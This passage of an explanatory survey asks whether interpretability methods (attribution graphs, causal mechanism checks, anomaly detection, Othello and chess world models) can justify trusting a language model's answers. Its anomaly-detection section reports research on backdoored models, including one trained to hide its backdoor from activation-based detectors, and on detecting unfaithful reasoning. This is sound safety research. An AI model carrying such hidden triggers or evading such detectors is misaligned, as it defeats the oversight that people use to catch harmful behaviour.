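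Putting the features in place of the neurons gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt and, at each layer, add whatever the features failed to reproduce. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though possibly by different steps.

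With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t)

The influences on a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers can work backwards from the answer to the words of the prompt. The full graph can have millions of connections, so they remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Then they group similar features by hand. Finally, they test the account by changing the grouped features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

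The graph for 36+59 shows the steps on each of Claude's two pathways. On the rough path, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to one for "a sum near 92". On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to one for the two combined, which leads to "a sum ending in 5". When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path shut down and the rough path stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. Doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though 6+6 ends in 2. The graph was enough to predict which part of the answer would change, but not always the new digit.

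These results support the cause premise. Adequacy can be checked with arithmetic. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the rough estimate and the last digit together give the right answer. In this simplified account, the method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, and here it was off by 3. Someone can accept 95 on these grounds without knowing how often the estimate is further off for other sums.

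In a more realistic example, from medicine, Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom to ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the patient's details, most strongly the pregnancy and the blood pressure, activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. Those features then activated others for its further symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented.

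A doctor would recognise this as a good reason for the question. In another case, the patient had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question is sensible, but features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) partly supported it, and those features received only weak input from any symptom in the prompt. A doctor who saw only the question would have no reason to suspect this. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their main example does not show that the tools are good enough for anyone to trust medical answers without an expert.

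### What one trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. They call the cases existence proofs, meaning each shows a mechanism at work in a particular context. They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but cannot guarantee it.

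A low success rate is less damaging for single decisions than it sounds if people can recognise the failures, because they can then check the answer in another way. Some failures are obvious. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the nodes for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, which nobody can interpret. They note that this prompt is atypical, so the features were likely to reproduce the model's activity poorly. This seriously weakens the per-input argument, because people most need explanations for unfamiliar inputs.

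Other gaps are easier to miss. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text following "(B)". It did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because attention made that selection and the method takes attention patterns as given. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds attention to the graphs and analyses several cases that were impossible to analyse before. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although an answer can depend on them. For example, Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and it answers questions about famous people partly because other features switch these off.

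Whether we can learn about other inputs from a trace depends on how much further work someone does. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. The connections they had seen for 36+59 were part of a general pattern, in which features for 6+9 and for 7+8 both lead to an answer ending in 5. They also used the full set of sums to correct some of their labels. From example texts alone, they had labeled a feature for 6+9 as one for any sum ending in 5. Anyone who trusted that label would have wrongly expected the feature to be active for 7+8.

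Lindsey and colleagues also found the 6+9 feature active outside ordinary sums, such as when the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959+36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6+9 features with those for 9+9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as the explanation of 36+59 would suggest. Outside addition, Ameisen and colleagues mostly found the connections between features hard to interpret across all inputs. Features that are never active together can still have strong connections, which have no effect on the model's behaviour.

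### Cheaper traces

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights, and later work has reduced the labour. A person needs one to two hours to label and group the features of a single graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to do this for about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one.

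Patel and colleagues tested their system on questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had shown that Haiku answers this question partly by way of Texas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Haiku answered Sacramento. Patel and colleagues' system found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 such questions put to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. These included questions that the model got wrong, so finding "Texas" in a graph is not enough to justify accepting the answer. On arithmetic, the system's labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew about.

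Other researchers avoid the replacement model and its errors by tracing the neurons themselves. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, chooses between verb forms such as "has" and "have". When they kept about 200 neurons and set the rest to their average activity, the model favored the right verb almost as strongly as before. *ADAG* (2026), from the same team, groups and describes such neurons automatically.

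This approach depends on being able to interpret neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the name "John" on one prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its activity on the two prompts seems unrelated until you look at what it adds to the output.

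Explaining each answer still takes computing time, whereas researchers need to study a whole algorithm only once. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), producing the graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

### Predicting wrong steps from the shape of a graph

Few people would read a graph before accepting each answer. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could use the graph to judge the answer instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and school word problems step by step, and replaced its neurons with features to build an attribution graph for each step. From each graph they calculated general properties, such as the number of active features, how strongly those features influenced the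 output, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these properties whether the step was right.

The table gives the chance, in percent, that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would score 50. The last row is the best result from ten methods that use only the model's output probabilities or simpler measurements of its internal activity.

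| Classifier trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

The graphs clearly helped when the classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of task, but how much this would help someone decide what to rely on varies by task. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier must also flag 37% of the right ones. A person who relied only on unflagged steps could use 63% of the right steps, and the odds of an error among the unflagged steps would be about 13 times lower than among all steps. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in word problems, the classifier must flag 80% of the right ones, and the odds of an error fall only about fourfold.

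One reason for the false alarms is that wrong steps often have graphs that look like those of right steps. When Zhao and colleagues plotted all the graphs together, those of wrong steps fell within the range of those of right steps, but some right steps had graphs in a region that contained no wrong ones. A step whose graph fell in that region would be a good candidate to rely on.

The graphs also helped the researchers find the causes of particular errors. Given 7 × ((5+9)+7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied the result by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they switched it off and ran the step again, the model wrote 14+7=21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak. These are single cases, but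 they show that a flagged graph can lead to an explanation a person can check.

Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding to serve as a practical verifier. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens of the written reasoning to find where that reasoning does not match the model's computation.

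The weak transfer between tasks is a more basic problem. A classifier trained on arithmetic did worse on word problems than a method that needs no graphs, and one trained on logic did worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy, but only for those three tasks. The classifier examines each answer separately, but it learned about wrong answers from other inputs. Before relying on it for a new kind of problem, someone would have to show that errors there leave the same traces, which is a claim about a whole domain.

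## The case for checking on each input that a known mechanism is at work

Zhao and colleagues trained their classifier to recognise wrong answers. Researchers can also start from right answers, by finding the mechanism that produces them on familiar inputs and then testing whether the same mechanism is running on each new input.

This approach combines parts of the global and per-input arguments. A test that detects algorithm A at work on the new input replaces the global argument's mechanism and membership premises. The argument then no longer depends on how the model behaves on the rest of the domain or how closely the input resembles the ones that researchers studied. The soundness premise remains, because A still has to give the right answer for this input. The argument now has the same form as the per-input one, with A as the cause and its soundness as the good reason. But people can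 study A in advance, so nobody has to interpret a new explanation for every answer.

### Swapping a variable between two prompts

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, built a test of this kind for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. In one of their tasks, which researchers call indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence with the name that is not repeated:

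*Then, Anna and Ben were working at the library. Ben decided to give a book to*

The right answer is Anna. Huang and colleagues took a high-level causal model of this task from earlier research. The causal model is a short description of the steps from the prompt to the answer. In the first step, the language model determines V, which is whether the unrepeated name came first or second. In the second step, it outputs the name in that position. For Anna and Ben, V is "first".

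To find V inside the network, the researchers used interchange interventions, which copy part of the network's internal state from one run into another. The run that supplies the copy is the source, and the run that receives it is the base. Suppose the base prompt is the one about Anna and Ben, and the source prompt is:

*Then, Carl and Dora were working at the station. Carl decided to give a ticket to*

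Here the answer is Dora and V is "second". If the researchers copy only V into the run on Anna and Ben, the model should answer Ben. Ben is the wrong answer to the base prompt and does not occur in the source prompt, so the copy must have carried a position rather than a name.

The internal state at any point is a long list of numbers, r, and V may be spread over many of them. The researchers therefore look for a subspace, a limited set of directions that together hold V. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, then Q<sup>T</sup>Q r is the part of r inside the subspace, and the swap is

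r<sub>new</sub> = (I − Q<sup>T</sup>Q) r<sub>base</sub> + Q<sup>T</sup>Q r<sub>source</sub>

The base run keeps everything outside the subspace and takes everything inside it from the source. For example, if the base state is (3, 5, 2), the source state is (−4, 1, 7) and the subspace is the first coordinate, the new state is (−4, 5, 2).

Huang and colleagues found Q with a training procedure called distributed alignment search. They drew 10,000 pairs of prompts from those that the language model answers correctly and made the swap for each pair. They adjusted Q to raise the probability of the answers that the causal model predicts, and left the language model's weights unchanged. For the name task, they used 256 directions at the second occurrence of the repeated name.

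### From swaps to a score for a new answer

The test, counterfactual simulation, copies V from the model's run on the new prompt (the source) into its runs on several base prompts that it answers correctly. Suppose the model answered the new prompt with the second name. If it used the familiar mechanism, V should be "second", and the model should now answer each base prompt with that prompt's second name. If it does so for 19 out of 20, the score is 0.95. If V was unclear on the new prompt, the model will keep its original answers to some base prompts, and the score will be lower.

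The score estimates P(Y|V), the probability of the answer Y given V alone. With B standing for everything else in the model's state,

P(Y|V) = Σ<sub>B</sub> P(Y|V, B) P(B|V) = E<sub>B</sub>[P(Y|V, B)]

The researchers choose the base prompts independently of the new one, so a simple average over base prompts estimates this quantity. The averaging matters because an oddity in the new prompt, such as a typo, could affect the answer without affecting V. That influence is absent from the base prompts, so only what V carries can change the answer.

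This method needs no examples of wrong answers, but every new answer requires an extra run for each base prompt. Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, which uses less compute but generally did worse. They trained a probe to read V's value and used the probe's confidence as the score, with no swaps.

### How well the check predicted right answers

Huang and colleagues also tested the method on four tasks besides the name task. The model had to judge whether a price lies between two limits, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each of the five tasks, they changed the prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate but left the correct procedure the same. For instance, using Chinese names in the name task lowered accuracy from 98% to 83%.

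They built each test set from equal numbers of right and wrong answers and, like Zhao and colleagues, measured performance by AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a method scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Counterfactual simulation improved the average by 13.84% over earlier methods and was best in 8 of the 10 changed settings. The table shows seven of them. The rival methods use the model's confidence in its answer, or a probe trained to predict correctness without knowledge of the mechanism.

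| Task | Change | Best rival method (%) | Counterfactual simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Chinese names | 76.7 | 99.7 |
| Prices | Different currency symbol | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Cities | Prompt in Japanese | 90.8 | 93.9 |
| Cities | Examples from Suriname | 85.8 | 93.1 |
| Exam questions | Distracting extra option | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Harry Potter | Longer passages | 93.1 | 86.0 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 73.9 | 77.2 |

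Counterfactual simulation's advantage came mainly from holding up better when the prompts changed. On familiar price questions, a probe scored 95.5% and counterfactual simulation 90.7%. With a different currency symbol, the probe fell to 62.7%, while the simulation lost five points. In the city task, the researchers also varied the country used for the examples in the prompt. The model got 89% of answers right with examples from Vietnam but 72% with examples from Suriname. The best confidence score became less informative as errors became more common, falling from 93.3% to 73.9%. Counterfactual simulation scored between 91% and 95% for all seven countries.

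These results are good evidence that a known mechanism can help people judge answers to unfamiliar prompts. But the same procedure remained correct after every change, so the experiment tested only whether the model still used that procedure, not whether the procedure was sound. AUC-ROC also measures only how well a method ranks answers. To decide which answers to rely on, people need a cut-off score, and a cut-off chosen on familiar inputs may accept more wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs.

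A later test on computer code was less favourable. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two language models whether programs were correct and tried to predict which verdicts were right. Here V was the model's internal assessment of the program. When they trained on one programming language and tested on another, a probe on V's subspace beat the confidence of one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, by 9 percentage points of AUC-ROC, and beat the best method without causal knowledge by an average of 4 points. The advantage was not consistent for the other model, gpt-oss-20b, or when they moved from one set of programming problems to another.

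Campos and colleagues found that the gain came from knowing the subspace, not from making the swaps. Finding useful signals may not always require interventions, either. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* that observed attention patterns could be used to predict how small bracket-checking models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why passing the check is not enough

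Checking for a mechanism requires knowing it first. Huang and colleagues took all five of their causal models from earlier research, and the one for exam questions was very incomplete. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only the multiple-choice format, so V records only which option the model is choosing, not how it reached that choice. On familiar exam questions, the check scored 78.5%, slightly below the model's own confidence at 81.0%. Huang and colleagues argue that even partial knowledge helps, and that automated tools could eventually propose causal models. Nobody yet has such a causal model for most questions people ask language models.

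A mechanism can also run as usual and give a wrong answer. Quirke and Barez's one-layer adder would pass a check on 555+446, where its usual procedure gives a wrong answer. In the name task, the model might clearly but mistakenly compute the position as "second". If the researchers take the expected position from the model's own answer, its answer to every base prompt will switch to that prompt's second name as expected, and the wrong answer will get a high score. Huang and colleagues also allow the expected position to come from the prompt. This would expose the mistake, but anyone who can work out the position from the prompt already knows the answer.

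Huang and colleagues found a related problem. Some variables in the earlier layers responded very well to swaps but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Researchers therefore need to choose a variable that differs between right and wrong answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends testing a circuit, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour, separately on prompts that the full model gets right and prompts that it gets wrong. On the second group, the circuit should reproduce the same wrong answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that parts of the network outside the circuit can also be important, for example in handling edge cases. A check that looks only at the main mechanism would miss their effect.

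Swaps can also mislead, because they can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways are inactive on all of the researchers' ordinary prompts, but a swap can push the model into an unnatural state that activates them. Liu and Chen then trained subspaces on a task in which the model chooses between "he" and "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, the planted parts caused most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful swaps.

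This seems to be much rarer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful swaps in GPT-2 and Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found possible cases in about 30% of successful swaps on a grammar task, but only when they forced the search to avoid the directions that carry the real variable. Their detector is unreliable for pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range, so the true rates could be higher.

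### Detecting unusual mechanisms without understanding the usual one

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that studies the theory of AI safety, proposed a method that does not need a human-written causal model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The cameras might show a diamond because the real one is still there, or because a thief has replaced it with a fake. The predicted images could be identical in both cases, so the owner needs to know why the model expects to see a diamond.

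For mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC proposes collecting situations in which the diamond really stayed in the vault, then finding an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts a diamond in those cases. When the model predicts a diamond in a new situation, an algorithm tests whether the same explanation covers this prediction. If it doesn't, the owner should not rely on the prediction. The result depends on whether the model handles the input in the normal way, however unusual or ordinary the input looks. People don't need to understand the explanation, as long as the algorithm can apply it.

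The explanation may have many parts, and a few of the collected situations may include undetected tampering. ARC therefore suggests flagging any new prediction that depends on a part that could be tampering. Suppose that three parts account for 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the predictions of a diamond, and the owner is confident that tampering accounts for less than 1%. Only the third part is small enough to be tampering, so the rule flags any new prediction that depends on it.

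ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". It has been trying to develop one from heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a problem without proving the result. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no further information, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90, and calculating the digits one by one gradually corrects it to the true sum, 78. (Arguments of this kind are also behind mechanistic estimates, which deduce a model's accuracy from its weights.)

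### Tests of anomaly detection

Experiments so far have used simpler substitutes for ARC's explanations. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained "quirky" language models that make systematic errors when the name Bob appears in the prompt. In the addition version, the model judges sums correctly for Alice, but for Bob it adds one to the first digit of the total, so that 12+14 is 36. A detector learns what normal activity looks like from Alice's prompts and then has to flag Bob's. The first results were promising, with an AUC-ROC of 94%.

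But a detector could do well just by noticing that the name Alice was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each type of character. They gave the detectors easy questions with some of the names and tested them on hard questions with others. Detection became harder on most of the tasks they compared, often much harder. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best detectors still separated the two types perfectly on arithmetic. On questions about city populations, however, the average detector scored 49.4% and the best only 58.1%, although the model had learned to answer differently for the two types. No detector worked for every model and task.

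In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) had better results with a method that does not use activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its loss on the new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the same mechanism produces the answers, the losses should rise and fall together. They tested this on models with backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. One model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography suggested a software engineer. Their method scored 98.2% at detecting this, while the best of four activation-based methods scored 76.1%. It also scored 100% on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

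A backdoor is easier to detect than most errors, because someone has deliberately trained the model to do something different when the trigger appears. The method also separated Alice's arithmetic from Bob's perfectly, but the test used only those two names and did not move from easy to hard questions. The method took 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 chip. It also requires trusted inputs for which people know that both the answer and the mechanism are normal. Sharkey and colleagues argue that anomaly detection needs better ways of dividing a network into mechanisms, because current tools show which features are active but not which mechanisms are.

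### Unusual but harmless mechanisms

A good answer can have an unusual cause. ARC describes a model that has only seen situations in which nobody tried to steal the diamond. If the model then finds a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond is safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag this plan just as it would flag tampering. When Paul Christiano (2022) posted the proposal on the Alignment Forum, a reader called Vaniver objected that in the typical important case, we want the model to act for unusual reasons.

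Detectors still flag Bob's rule when it gives the right answer. With Mistral 7B, a detector that Johnston and colleagues tested scored 84.1% on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules agree and 80.7% where they differ. A false alarm may waste only the time needed to check an answer independently. But if a detector flags nearly every unfamiliar input, people will have to check all of those answers, which is what they hoped to avoid.

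ARC suggested a possible solution using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a new defence stops the thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there, as in the situations the owner collected. If the thief tampers with both sensors, the readings agree for a different reason. The detector could therefore accept an unusual cause if that cause produces both readings by keeping the diamond in place. ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it could settle what counts as an explanation, because whether the idea works depends on that.

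## Whether a learned world model makes answers sound: Othello, chess, Go and planetary orbits

Once we know that a network adds column by column, we can use the rules of arithmetic to prove that its answers are right. Few tasks allow such a proof. For the rest, people often appeal to evidence that the model has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the state of what it is predicting, such as a game board, that it uses to produce its output. A network that works out the position and applies the rules of the game to it should be right in any position, including those reached by unusual moves, where a network that had only memorised common sequences would fail.

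This reasoning combines three claims:

1. **The state can be decoded.** An observer can read the board from the model's activations.
2. **The state is used.** The model's output depends on that representation of the board.
3. **The rule is right.** What the model does with the board gives correct answers throughout D.

The last of these is the soundness premise, and the other two are about mechanism. As with the adders, a probe can show that the state can be decoded, but showing that the output depends on it requires an intervention, such as editing the model's internal representation of the board. Establishing whether the rule is right requires a proof, or a comparison with correct answers across D that includes the inputs on which a plausible wrong rule would fail.

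Researchers use "world model" for different combinations of these claims. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition based on decoding. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the data that the network receives, f<sub>1</sub> the first part of the network's computation, and φ(w) a simplified description of the world. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, for which

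g(f<sub>1</sub>(α(w))) = φ(w)

For a network that reads lists of Othello moves, α(w) is the list and φ(w) is the colour of every square. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute φ(w) directly from α(w). Otherwise the probe has only found something that was already in the data. On this definition, a program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly from a lookup table has no world model.

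In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead judge a model by its behaviour. They say it has recovered the rules of a game if it can produce every legal sequence and no illegal ones. The lookup table could meet this standard. The standard is closer to what someone relying on the model needs, but nobody can check every sequence in a game as large as Othello.

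### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can change discs on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. They chose Othello because it has far too many possible games to memorise. The move Othello-GPT rates most likely is illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

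Li and colleagues tested whether the model tracked the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board.

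The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda argued that the network had learned the process that generated the games, not just surface statistics about the moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes using these labels are over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth of the network's eight layers.

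*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why these labels suit the task. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. A linear probe for "black" would need to reverse its reading after every turn, and it can't. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

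With the new labels, adding a single direction to the activations was enough to change a disc's owner and the predicted moves. The edits were imperfect, since newly legal moves got noticeably less probability than moves that had been legal all along. Experiments with smaller versions of the network also showed that a layer can encode the board but have little influence on the output. Even so, there is strong evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board and uses it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also trained seven language models on Othello and reported that all of them learned the board layout, so the finding does not depend on one design.

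### Many local rules

None of this shows how the network updates the board or picks out the legal moves. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Singh and colleagues extend, found many separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board, rather than the single procedure for every square that a short computer program would use. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

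This rule is a heuristic. It checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns them, so it sometimes responds when the move has not trapped those discs. Lin and colleagues found that later layers correct the model's internal board state. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT's algorithm is just a collection of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

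Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They fitted a decision tree, with at most four questions in a row about the board, to the activity of each neuron. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. To test whether the neurons do what their trees describe, the researchers chose one pattern of discs that makes a move to a given square legal, and disabled the neurons that respond to it. For squares outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal.

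The tenfold difference shows that the neurons are specific to their patterns. But in most positions the move kept a substantial part of its probability, so other mechanisms must also support it. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar describes one candidate, in which attention copies the colour of each square from earlier moves. Maar also hypothesised that neurons use a particular set of rules to work out which discs change colour, and then disproved this. Maar calls the result mild evidence against the theory of Lin and colleagues, because the hypothesis covered only a very specific set of rules.

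A network made entirely of local rules can still be sound. In Othello, a disc placed in a corner can trap a line in three directions, with one to six enemy discs in each, so 18 patterns make the move legal. A network that checks all the patterns at once, separately for each square, would need many local rules but could still be exactly right. Establishing soundness takes more work for a collection of heuristics than for a single procedure that covers all squares, which needs only one proof, because someone has to check that every error made by one rule is corrected by another.

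Othello-GPT's errors suggest that the corrections are incomplete. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves across 1,000 games. This probability rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. It is much higher than the error rate of one in 10,000 because that rate counts only cases where the top prediction is illegal. Always taking the top prediction is therefore much safer than sampling moves in proportion to their probabilities.

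Cao and colleagues also found that illegal moves can be partly detected from the activations. They measured how far the activations shift from one turn to the next, then compared the turns from a given move onwards with the turns before it. This method, which uses no examples labelled as legal or illegal, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. The best of eight ways of re-expressing the activations as sparse features raised this to about 75%, but many illegal moves still scored much the same as legal ones. The researchers have not yet tested whether pushing the activations in the corresponding direction makes the network produce illegal moves.

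### Two routes to the same position

A high share of legal moves can be poor evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can fail only by picking a full column. Detecting such a model requires testing sequences of moves long enough to reveal how two positions differ.

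One of the coherence tests, the compression test, uses two games that have reached the same position. In Othello, for instance, the openings D3, C3, C4 and C4, C3, D3 lead to the same board, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations in which the model gives every move a probability above 1% after the first game. If the model gives any of those moves a probability of 1% or less after the second game, it fails the test for that pair.

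The distinction test takes two different positions and looks for the shortest continuations that are legal from one but illegal from the other. Precision is the share of continuations the model marks as distinguishing the positions that actually do so. Recall is the share of continuations that do distinguish them that the model marks as such.

Li and colleagues had also trained an Othello model on games from championship tournaments. Both models did well on the earlier tests of legal moves and probe accuracy, but Vafa and colleagues found that they differed greatly in coherence. In a further experiment, shown in the last three rows of the table, the researchers replaced some of the model's moves with random legal ones and counted the games it completed without an illegal move.

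| Test | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

Before any replacements, a user could not have told the two models apart by their games. The replacement moves were all legal, but many were ones a strong player would never make, so they led to positions unlike those in championship games. The model trained on random games had learned from such positions. Its good results are therefore strong evidence that it applies the rules consistently across the unusually wide range of positions that random play can reach. These results do not rule out rare errors, since the tests use samples and ignore any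 move with a probability of 1% or less.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar failure in models trained on directions for Manhattan taxi journeys. A model trained on shortest routes almost always gave a legal next turn, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time, but this did not make the model reliable. Its compression score was 0.10, and when the researchers forced it to make a different legal turn just 1% of the time, only 69% of its routes remained valid.

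A low coherence score does not always mean that a model will fail in use. Another model, trained on random walks through the city, failed the compression test for half the states. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time in the detour test, in which the researchers replaced half of its turns with random legal ones. The detour test is more informative for deciding whether to rely on a model, because it measures errors in the answers people would use.

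### Chess: legal moves and good moves

A chess player needs to know which moves are legal and which are good. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested the two separately. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million chess positions, each labelled with the best move according to Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. The input gives the whole position, so the network does not have to work out the state from a list of moves. This makes chess a fairly direct test of whether the network applies the right rule.

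Before training, the researchers removed every position that had more pieces of one type than a player starts with, such as three white queens, or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. These can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes another piece. The researchers later used these kinds of position, and several others, as unfamiliar inputs. Among the others is Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. The most extreme boards have 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks, plus the two kings.

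| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) | In Stockfish's top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Surplus pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
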